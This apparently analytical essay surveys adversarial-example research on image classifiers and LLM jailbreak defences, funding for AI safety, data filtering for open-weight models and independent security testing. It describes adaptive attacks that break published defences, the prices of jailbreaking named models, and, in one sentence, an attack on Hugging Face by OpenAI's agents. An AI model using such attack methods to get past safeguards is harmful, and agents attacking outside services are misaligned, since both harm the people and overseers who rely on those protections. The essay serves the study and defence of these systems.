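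Pictures that fool one network often fool others with a different design or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered an explanation for this and tested a remedy called adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a network's training pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who wrote the paper, all worked at Google, so companies paid for part of this research from early on.

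Much of the later work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photo consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual rule lets an attacker change each number by at most 8. That allows up to 17^3072 versions of one photo, a number with nearly 3,800 digits, so nobody can test them all.

### Training against the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned adversarial training into a precise problem. They look for the network settings θ that minimise

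ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is a picture, y is its correct label, and D is the range of pictures that the network has to deal with.
- δ is the attacker's change, and S is the set of changes that the rule allows.
- L, the loss, measures how wrong the network's answer is.
- "max" picks the allowed change that makes the answer most wrong.
- E takes the average over all the pictures.

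This combines the average case and the worst case, because it assumes the worst change to each picture but an ordinary mix of pictures.

Suppose one network has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered pictures and 5 after the worst allowed changes, while another has 0.3 and 1. The first network is better by the objective used in ordinary training, and the second is better by the one used in adversarial training. A customer who never faces an attacker is better off with the first network.

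In practice, the training program can't find the exact worst change, so it searches for a very bad one, trains the network on the result, and repeats this for each picture. With a common choice of settings, the search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

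The best network built by Mądry and colleagues labelled 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under their strongest attack. The researchers concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to attack their work.

### What a certificate guarantees

As with seL4, the alternative to testing is proof. A certified defence proves that no allowed change to a given picture can alter the label the network gives it.

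If a network labels 32 out of 100 test pictures correctly and has a certificate for each of those 32, its accuracy under attack is at least 32%. Some of the other pictures may be safe too, but nobody has proved it. Certificates therefore give a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and actual attacks give an upper limit.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, includes a certified network from 2020 whose provable accuracy (32.2%) is almost the same as its accuracy under attack (32.6%). But it labels only 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, so few customers would want it. Mądry and colleagues' uncertified method does better both on unaltered pictures (87.1%) and under attack (44.0%).

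A certificate also covers only the changes that the rule allows, so it doesn't cover the effects of rain on a photo. For a new picture whose correct label nobody knows, it shows that an attacker can't use those changes to alter the network's answer, but the answer may already be wrong.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most certification methods either couldn't scale to large image datasets or needed a lot of extra computation. They expect certifying language models to be harder still, because the models are much larger and language is complex.

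### Twenty failures out of 22

Most published defences had no proof, only the results of their inventors' own tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences, all accepted at a leading machine learning conference. It found that seven of them mainly made adversarial examples harder for existing attack programs to find, without removing them. New attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. One defence's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

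The remaining two used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method still got 47% of the CIFAR-10 pictures right, which was consistent with their claims.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. The share of new defences with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then got past all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all of these had come with adaptive tests. For most of the thirteen, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model without the new defence.

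Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools to break the thirteen defences. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted the results when told about them, and the other didn't reply.

Across the two studies, 20 of 22 defences failed at least partly. This isn't a fair estimate for the whole field, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas. But expert reviewers had accepted all 22 for publication. The inventors had little reason to attack their own work as hard as possible, since a successful attack might have kept the paper from being published.

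In 2020 other researchers released AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that anyone can run. They ran it on more than 50 defended models and often found accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published figure, as *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

AutoAttack isn't enough by itself to test a defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. On RobustBench, one defence scores 18.5% under AutoAttack but only 7.4% under a more persistent attack. The leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Even so, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a model with a score of 75.3% as the most robust on CIFAR-10, although RobustBench had already corrected that score to 73.1%.

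### Seven years of progress on tiny photos

The table shows leading results on CIFAR-10 from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. The estimate for people comes from Bartoldson and colleagues.

| Year | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
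| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| People | – | about 90% |

This is real progress, and accuracy on unaltered images also improved. But about half of the gain in accuracy under attack came in the first two years, and the 2024 result still ranked first in April 2026.

The later gains needed a lot of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues at a US Department of Energy laboratory trained their best network with 300 million artificial images and more than 10^21 operations. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, up to a billion times as many. This would take 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. They expect accuracy to level off near 90% even with unlimited computing.

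One team wanted to know why accuracy on attacked pictures would stop improving, so three of its members tried to classify the 2,629 that had fooled their network. On average, they classified about 64% correctly. If they had also classified the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%. This is a rough estimate from three people who knew the subject well, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not them.

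Many of these mistakes occurred because the pictures no longer clearly showed what their labels said. The researchers judged this to be true of 727 pictures, some of which the attack had turned into recognisable pictures of something else. The rule assumed that changes of up to 8 never matter to a person, which seems to be false for about 7% of the test pictures. Researchers in the field had spent thousands of hours working toward a target that nobody could fully reach.

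Results are worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench gets 75.2% of unaltered pictures right and 42.7% under attack. Defences also tend to protect against only the kind of change that researchers trained them for. *Auto-ART* describes a study of nine kinds of attack on 16 models, in which worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

Customers would also have to accept the "robustness tax" that FAR.AI described. The best ordinary network mislabels 0.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the 2024 network in the table mislabels 6.3%, nearly 13 times as many. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found that the defended ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

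Few companies seem to have wanted this trade. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but called the threat "futuristic" and had no tools for dealing with it. That fits the view that companies stop at the product-grade standard, although they may have been right about the threat.

### The field's criticism of itself

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games". Their most convincing example is someone illegally streaming a boxing match who wants to get past a program that detects copyrighted video. The viewers don't mind if the picture has an odd border or someone has filmed it off a television. The pirate therefore has no reason to keep changes to the video invisible, and a defence against invisible changes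 won't help much.

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to begin with a real attacker and ask what that person can do, what they know about the system, and whether they or the defender moves first. They accepted studying tiny changes to inputs for scientific reasons but objected to presenting the results as security.

Language models have made the threat more realistic, but they have also made the research harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give three reasons:

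1. The problem is harder to define. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but people disagree about which answers are harmful, and no rule like "change each number by at most 8" limits what an attacker can write.
2. It is harder to solve. With pictures, programs could search for the worst input better than people could. With language models, skilled people still found better attacks than programs did, so defenders couldn't automatically generate the worst cases to train on.
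3. It is harder to evaluate. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes a test hard to repeat.

By 2025 researchers had found that recent defences for language models also failed under adaptive attacks after looking strong in their inventors' tests.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they think worst-case security has barely improved. Two of the four work at Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. The best-defended models have improved since they wrote, but government testers still find ways to get past their defenses.

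Schwinn and colleagues make a similar complaint about benchmarks. Some count a model as insecure if it reproduces copyrighted text, even if its developer never tried to prevent that. A low score may then reflect the developer's decision rather than a successful attack. They suggest simpler tests whose results everyone can agree on, such as training a model to hide a secret key and seeing whether anyone can extract it.

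This advice seems to conflict with Gilmer and colleagues, who thought the old problems were too artificial. Rando and colleagues sensibly suggest that researchers should state in each paper whether they are studying a real security weakness or trying to advance scientific understanding. A hidden key is a good subject for the second kind of paper, but success at hiding it isn't evidence that a model won't help a terrorist.

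Schwinn and colleagues also point out one way language models are easier to defend than image models. Early detectors of altered images mostly failed because the changes were tiny and meant nothing to a person, but a dangerous question or answer has a meaning that a separate classifier can recognise. Production classifiers rely on this and have done much better than the image defences did.

### A bad investment or a good one?

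Research on adversarial examples achieved little for its cost if the aim was to make image classifiers secure. By 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers on the subject. There doesn't seem to be a published total for their cost, but if each took half a year of work by someone who costs $150,000 a year, together they cost about $225 million. Seven years after Mądry and colleagues' paper, the best network under attack still got a quarter of the tiny photos in a standard test wrong.

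The research looks more successful if its aim was to learn how to test defences. The field made adaptive attacks the standard test, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out guidelines for testing. Anthropic now uses adaptive attacks in its prompt injection tests.

The research also trained people whom companies later hired. Nicholas Carlini worked on the 2018 study at the University of California, Berkeley, and the National Science Foundation paid for part of the project. He was at Google by the time of the 2020 study and later joined Anthropic. Public money thus helped train someone whose skills AI companies wanted, though one career doesn't show how many others followed the same path.

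Adversarial training is the clearest example of this research leading to a deployed safeguard. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on images, Mądry and colleagues made it reliable, and Athalye and colleagues confirmed that it held up when most other defences didn't. Rando and colleagues list training against known successful attacks among the existing defences for language models, with examples from 2022 and 2024. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, when it trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon had used against Fable 5.

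Adversarial training is weaker for language models than in its original form. Mądry and colleagues' method searches for the most damaging change to an input that a fixed rule allows, while companies can mostly train language models only against attacks that someone has already found. The basic idea is also simple enough that companies might have thought of it without the academic work.

Researchers also made some progress in understanding the problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the range of pictures that a network confidently labels as a cat. These pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with roughly 20 for real photos of cats. The range is so broad that almost any picture is close to one the network would label as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with narrower ranges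 were more robust, but even the best were far from the human range. This may explain why the problem is so hard to solve, though it doesn't yet provide a defence.

The more favourable reading seems right about what proved useful, but it doesn't show that the money was well spent. The 2018 evaluation study had three authors and the 2020 one had four. These researchers needed other people's defences to attack, but they probably didn't need thousands of papers of them. A funder who had paid for more attackers and fewer defences might have learned the same lessons sooner and for much less money.

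### Choosing better projects

The record gives funders a good reason to pay for independent attacks on every defence they support. Suppose a foundation has $2.2 million and each new defence costs $100,000 to develop. It can fund 22, and if they do as well as those in the two studies, two will work, but the foundation won't know which. If it also spends $20,000 per defence on outside attackers, it can fund only 18, of which one or two will work, but it will have a much better idea which. The attackers should be paid whether or not they succeed, and they shouldn't need the inventor's approval to publish.

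A funder should also find out early how costs rise. Seven years after Mądry and colleagues' paper, Bartoldson and colleagues published a paper with their estimates. A rougher version could have shown much sooner that larger networks and more data wouldn't be enough. The same paper's small study of human performance was cheap and found a flaw in the benchmark, so someone should run that kind of check before hundreds of teams start competing for a higher score.

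A defence's effect on ordinary users deserves the same attention. Customers won't use a defence that makes a product 13 times as likely to be wrong unless a law requires it or an attack would be very expensive for them. Before paying for a second round of work, a funder could ask a developer to state in writing how much accuracy, speed or money it would give up for the defence.

Academic researchers can't match the companies' computing power, and Schwinn and colleagues think they shouldn't try. In their view, the advantage of universities is independence, since academics can attack a product without worrying about its sales. They recommend open models and repeatable tests. Companies could help by keeping fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period, so that others can still attack a promising defence months later.

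## What outside funders could pay for

Outside funders can afford many carefully chosen projects, but they can't match what AI companies spend. The table gives rough estimates for five of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety. The figures cover all their AI safety work, including but not limited to robustness.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
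| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Total | $525m | $1,730m |

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is not really an outside funder. Other funders may also come to depend on the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and wrote that it depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. A donor whose wealth rises with an AI company's share price may be less keen to pay for tests that embarrass the company.

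AI companies don't seem to publish their dollar spending on safeguards, but some figures on computing are available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its computing. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in mid-July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

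If a company buys $10 billion of research computing, 6% is $600 million, more than all five funders gave in 2025. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Coefficient's expected AI safety budget for 2026 is less than 1% of that.

Coefficient is also short of people to assess grants. It expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and some money goes unspent for lack of staff. A project that takes months to check therefore uses staff time that could go to assessing other grants.

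### Three tests for a project

A project is a good candidate for outside money if it passes three tests:

- No company gains enough from the work to do it anyway.
- Outsiders can do it without access to a company's production systems.
- Someone will adopt the result.

A rough formula shows how these fit together. Let B be the benefit to society if the project works and people use it. Let c be the chance that a company would have done the work anyway, s the chance that outsiders succeed, and a the chance that someone adopts the result. The grant is then worth about

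B × (1 − c) × s × a

Suppose each of two hypothetical projects would produce $100 million in benefits if it succeeded and was used. The first is a new jailbreak filter for a leading company's chatbot. The company has a 90% chance of building it anyway, outsiders have a 50% chance of success, and the company has an 80% chance of using their version, so the grant is worth $4 million. The second is a way to make open-weight models safer. There is a 30% chance that a company builds it anyway, a 30% chance that outsiders succeed, and only a 20% chance that their version is used, so the grant is worth $4.2 million.

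If the funder could raise the chance of adoption to 60%, the open-weight project would be worth $12.6 million. The filter would be worth at most $5 million even if adoption were certain, because the company would probably have built one anyway. These estimates are hard to make in practice, partly because a company may have skipped a project for the good reason that it was unlikely to work.

### Redwood's story filter

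Redwood Research's early attempt at a very reliable text filter shows what a small outside group could do. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took a language model that continues stories and added a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. The task was a harmless stand-in for jobs where one failure could be a catastrophe.

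They hired contractors to find injuries that the classifier missed, and trained it on those examples. They did this in three rounds with different kinds of attack, including one in which software helped the contractors search. The table shows the average time contractors took to find one mistake.

| | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

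The 44-minute figure has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. If contractors earned $30 an hour, the cost of finding a mistake without the software rose from $10 to $22, which is an improvement but wouldn't stop anyone who badly wanted to find one.

The training didn't change the classifier's ordinary performance. Of about 100,000 new pieces of story, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of these both before and after the training. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the model could write another one. A biologist whose question is blocked has no equally easy alternative.

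Four months later, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the work "fell well short" of its target and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. The team suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. They had used small models, retrained them too rarely, and given contractors instructions that led them to write borderline examples instead of blatant ones. They concluded that robustness wouldn't come easily to a team that made many mistakes, but they didn't think they had shown that a better project would fail.

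The project needed nothing from any AI company, and companies had little commercial reason to do the work themselves because ChatGPT hadn't come out yet. But few people needed a filter for fan fiction, so the benefit had to come from what other researchers learned from the project. A similar grant would be harder to justify now, because companies do this work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,736 hours on a single version of its classifiers.

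### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Outside money may be better spent on open-weight models. Their developers can't monitor or ban people who download them, and safeguards added late in training are easy to remove. A few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, consistently undid the earlier methods reviewed in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

O'Brien and colleagues, who mostly worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might teach the model about biological weapons. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. In a looser version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage, and some were restored. The filtering used less than 1%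 of the computing needed to train the model.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on biology that relates to weapons but is fairly harmless in itself. Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered models did much worse on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects.

Next, the researchers retrained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the best alternative safeguards. This matters because businesses often retrain open-weight models for innocent reasons.

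The protection is less impressive when measured in money. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can do 100 steps can probably do thousands more. They think the bigger obstacle is finding good text to train on. The test questions and documents they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. Truly dangerous material may be harder to collect, and nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

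The method failed on an "open-book" test, where filtered models did well when given a passage containing the missing information. Another safeguard, added after training, prevented this, but no model withstood retraining combined with the open-book test.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the dangerous text can also read it without a model. That makes the failure less worrying for simple facts, but a capable model might still help someone understand and apply what they found. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent harmful behavior such as abusive language. The team also tried teaching models false biology, but found no convincing evidence that it worked better than filtering alone.

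A company that runs its model on its own servers could use the open-book result by filtering the model that everyone uses and letting it consult a restricted library when it works for a verified biologist. This would be close to Greenblatt's proposal but wouldn't require a second model.

Researchers are still improving data filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the training data and trained a small model to get worse at such text as it learned everything else. To bring this model up to an unfiltered model's level, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as they would if the model had only been filtered. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since few customers would want a model that knew no medicine. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving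 out viral proteins tended to weaken larger models more than smaller ones. This is encouraging because the most dangerous models will probably be large.

Outside funders could support work on many unsolved problems. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences, but warns that researchers don't yet know which texts give a model which abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists realistic tests of tampering, staged release, and ways to monitor how people use released models.

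This work does well on two of the tests. A developer that gives its model away gains little by protecting strangers from misuse, and outsiders can train models themselves. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the training run costs about $40,000. A grant could pay for several such models, though not for a leading one, which may need thousands of times as much computation.

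Adoption is less certain. A developer has to filter the data before training starts, so it can't add this protection to a finished model. By 2025 several leading developers had said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Grants from a model developer

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers people who study the safety of open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. The stated aims are to make models safer to publish, understand how alignment fails, and measure and forecast risk. One suggested project is to train a model to be much better at defensive security work, such as detecting attacks, while improving its ability to carry out attacks as little as possible.

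The company publishes open-weight models, so it isn't an outside funder. It can use the results directly, so they are probably more likely to be adopted than results from most academic grants. But credits can't be used to pay salaries, and a researcher who finds a serious weakness in the company's own models would have to criticise the sponsor.

### When the defence already exists

The strongest objection to more research grants comes from FAR.AI's own tests. Timm and colleagues say that public defences already in use at several companies are enough to meet their minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." If so, the weaker companies need to adopt defences that others have already developed, and a research grant can't make them do that.

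An attacker can pick the weakest model, so the lowest price of a jailbreak across all models matters most. In FAR.AI's July tests of four models, the lowest price was $58, for Grok 4.5. Even a much stronger defence for Claude Fable 5 would not have changed that. Fixing Grok would have raised the lowest price to $278, the figure for Gemini, and fixing both would have raised it to more than $14,000. Even then, attackers could have turned to an open-weight model.

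The objection doesn't rule out all research. The minimum standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which even the best-defended companies can't fully stop. Adopting safeguards also takes work. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company can't just copy them out of a paper.

Reporting a weakness to a company often isn't enough to get it fixed. FAR.AI tests models for several leading developers before release and has contacts at others. Even so, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable, and don't promise to act. Researchers may also break a developer's rules just by testing its model, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

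According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the lack of a common legal minimum means that a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards.

### Standards, free tools and procurement

Independent testing against a public standard is probably the best option for a philanthropist. A company has little reason to pay for tests that may embarrass it, and testers need only the access that any customer can buy. The tests can also be cheap. Based on FAR.AI's average costs, its random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, excluding staff time. Coefficient wants to recruit founders for new organisations that would audit AI companies or publish a credible scorecard of them.

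A fixed list of attacks would soon lose its value, because a company could block only the attacks on the list. FAR.AI plans to update its standard and withholds some attacks. A funder should therefore expect to pay for testing every year, just as seL4's proofs have to be maintained.

Some scrutiny of a company requires its cooperation. Redwood Research, which Coefficient supports with a $36 million grant, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Stan reported. Redwood presumably needed OpenAI's records, which OpenAI could have refused to share.

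Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could spread good practice quickly, but its founders have an interest in a standard that their own products can meet, and xAI and DeepSeek are not among them. Outside funders could pay for testers whose income doesn't come from the founders.

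Free tools would help the many small firms that sell access to open-weight models and can't afford a team like Anthropic's. A funder could pay to build and maintain a free safeguard classifier, and to write instructions for monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity. Attackers could practise privately on a public classifier, so each firm would still need to train its own copy on secret examples.

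Free tools are unlikely to change what a rich company does. In July, for example, Google already had the means to block dangerous requests but used them mostly for requests about biology.

A company like that might respond to large customers such as governments. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests making the minimum standard a condition of public contracts. Under such a rule, xAI would have had to pass to get the $200 million contract that the Pentagon announced in 2025. The tests would have to cover the version that the government uses, and xAI would have to keep passing after each update.

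Such a rule can fail if agencies keep waiving it, as they did with the Orange Book's higher classes. The minimum standard may be easier to enforce because several companies already sell products that seem to meet it, so an agency can insist on it and still choose among modern models.

Philanthropists can't write procurement rules, but they can pay for the tests, for template contract terms, and for experts to advise agencies that lack their own. Banks and hospitals could then use the same contract terms at almost no cost.

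Procurement puts little pressure on a developer that gives its model away and sells nothing to governments. A government could refuse to buy from cloud companies that host the model without safeguards, but this wouldn't affect people who run it on their own computers. Almost all the protection in their copies has to come from what the developer did before publishing the model, which makes work on filtering training data more valuable.
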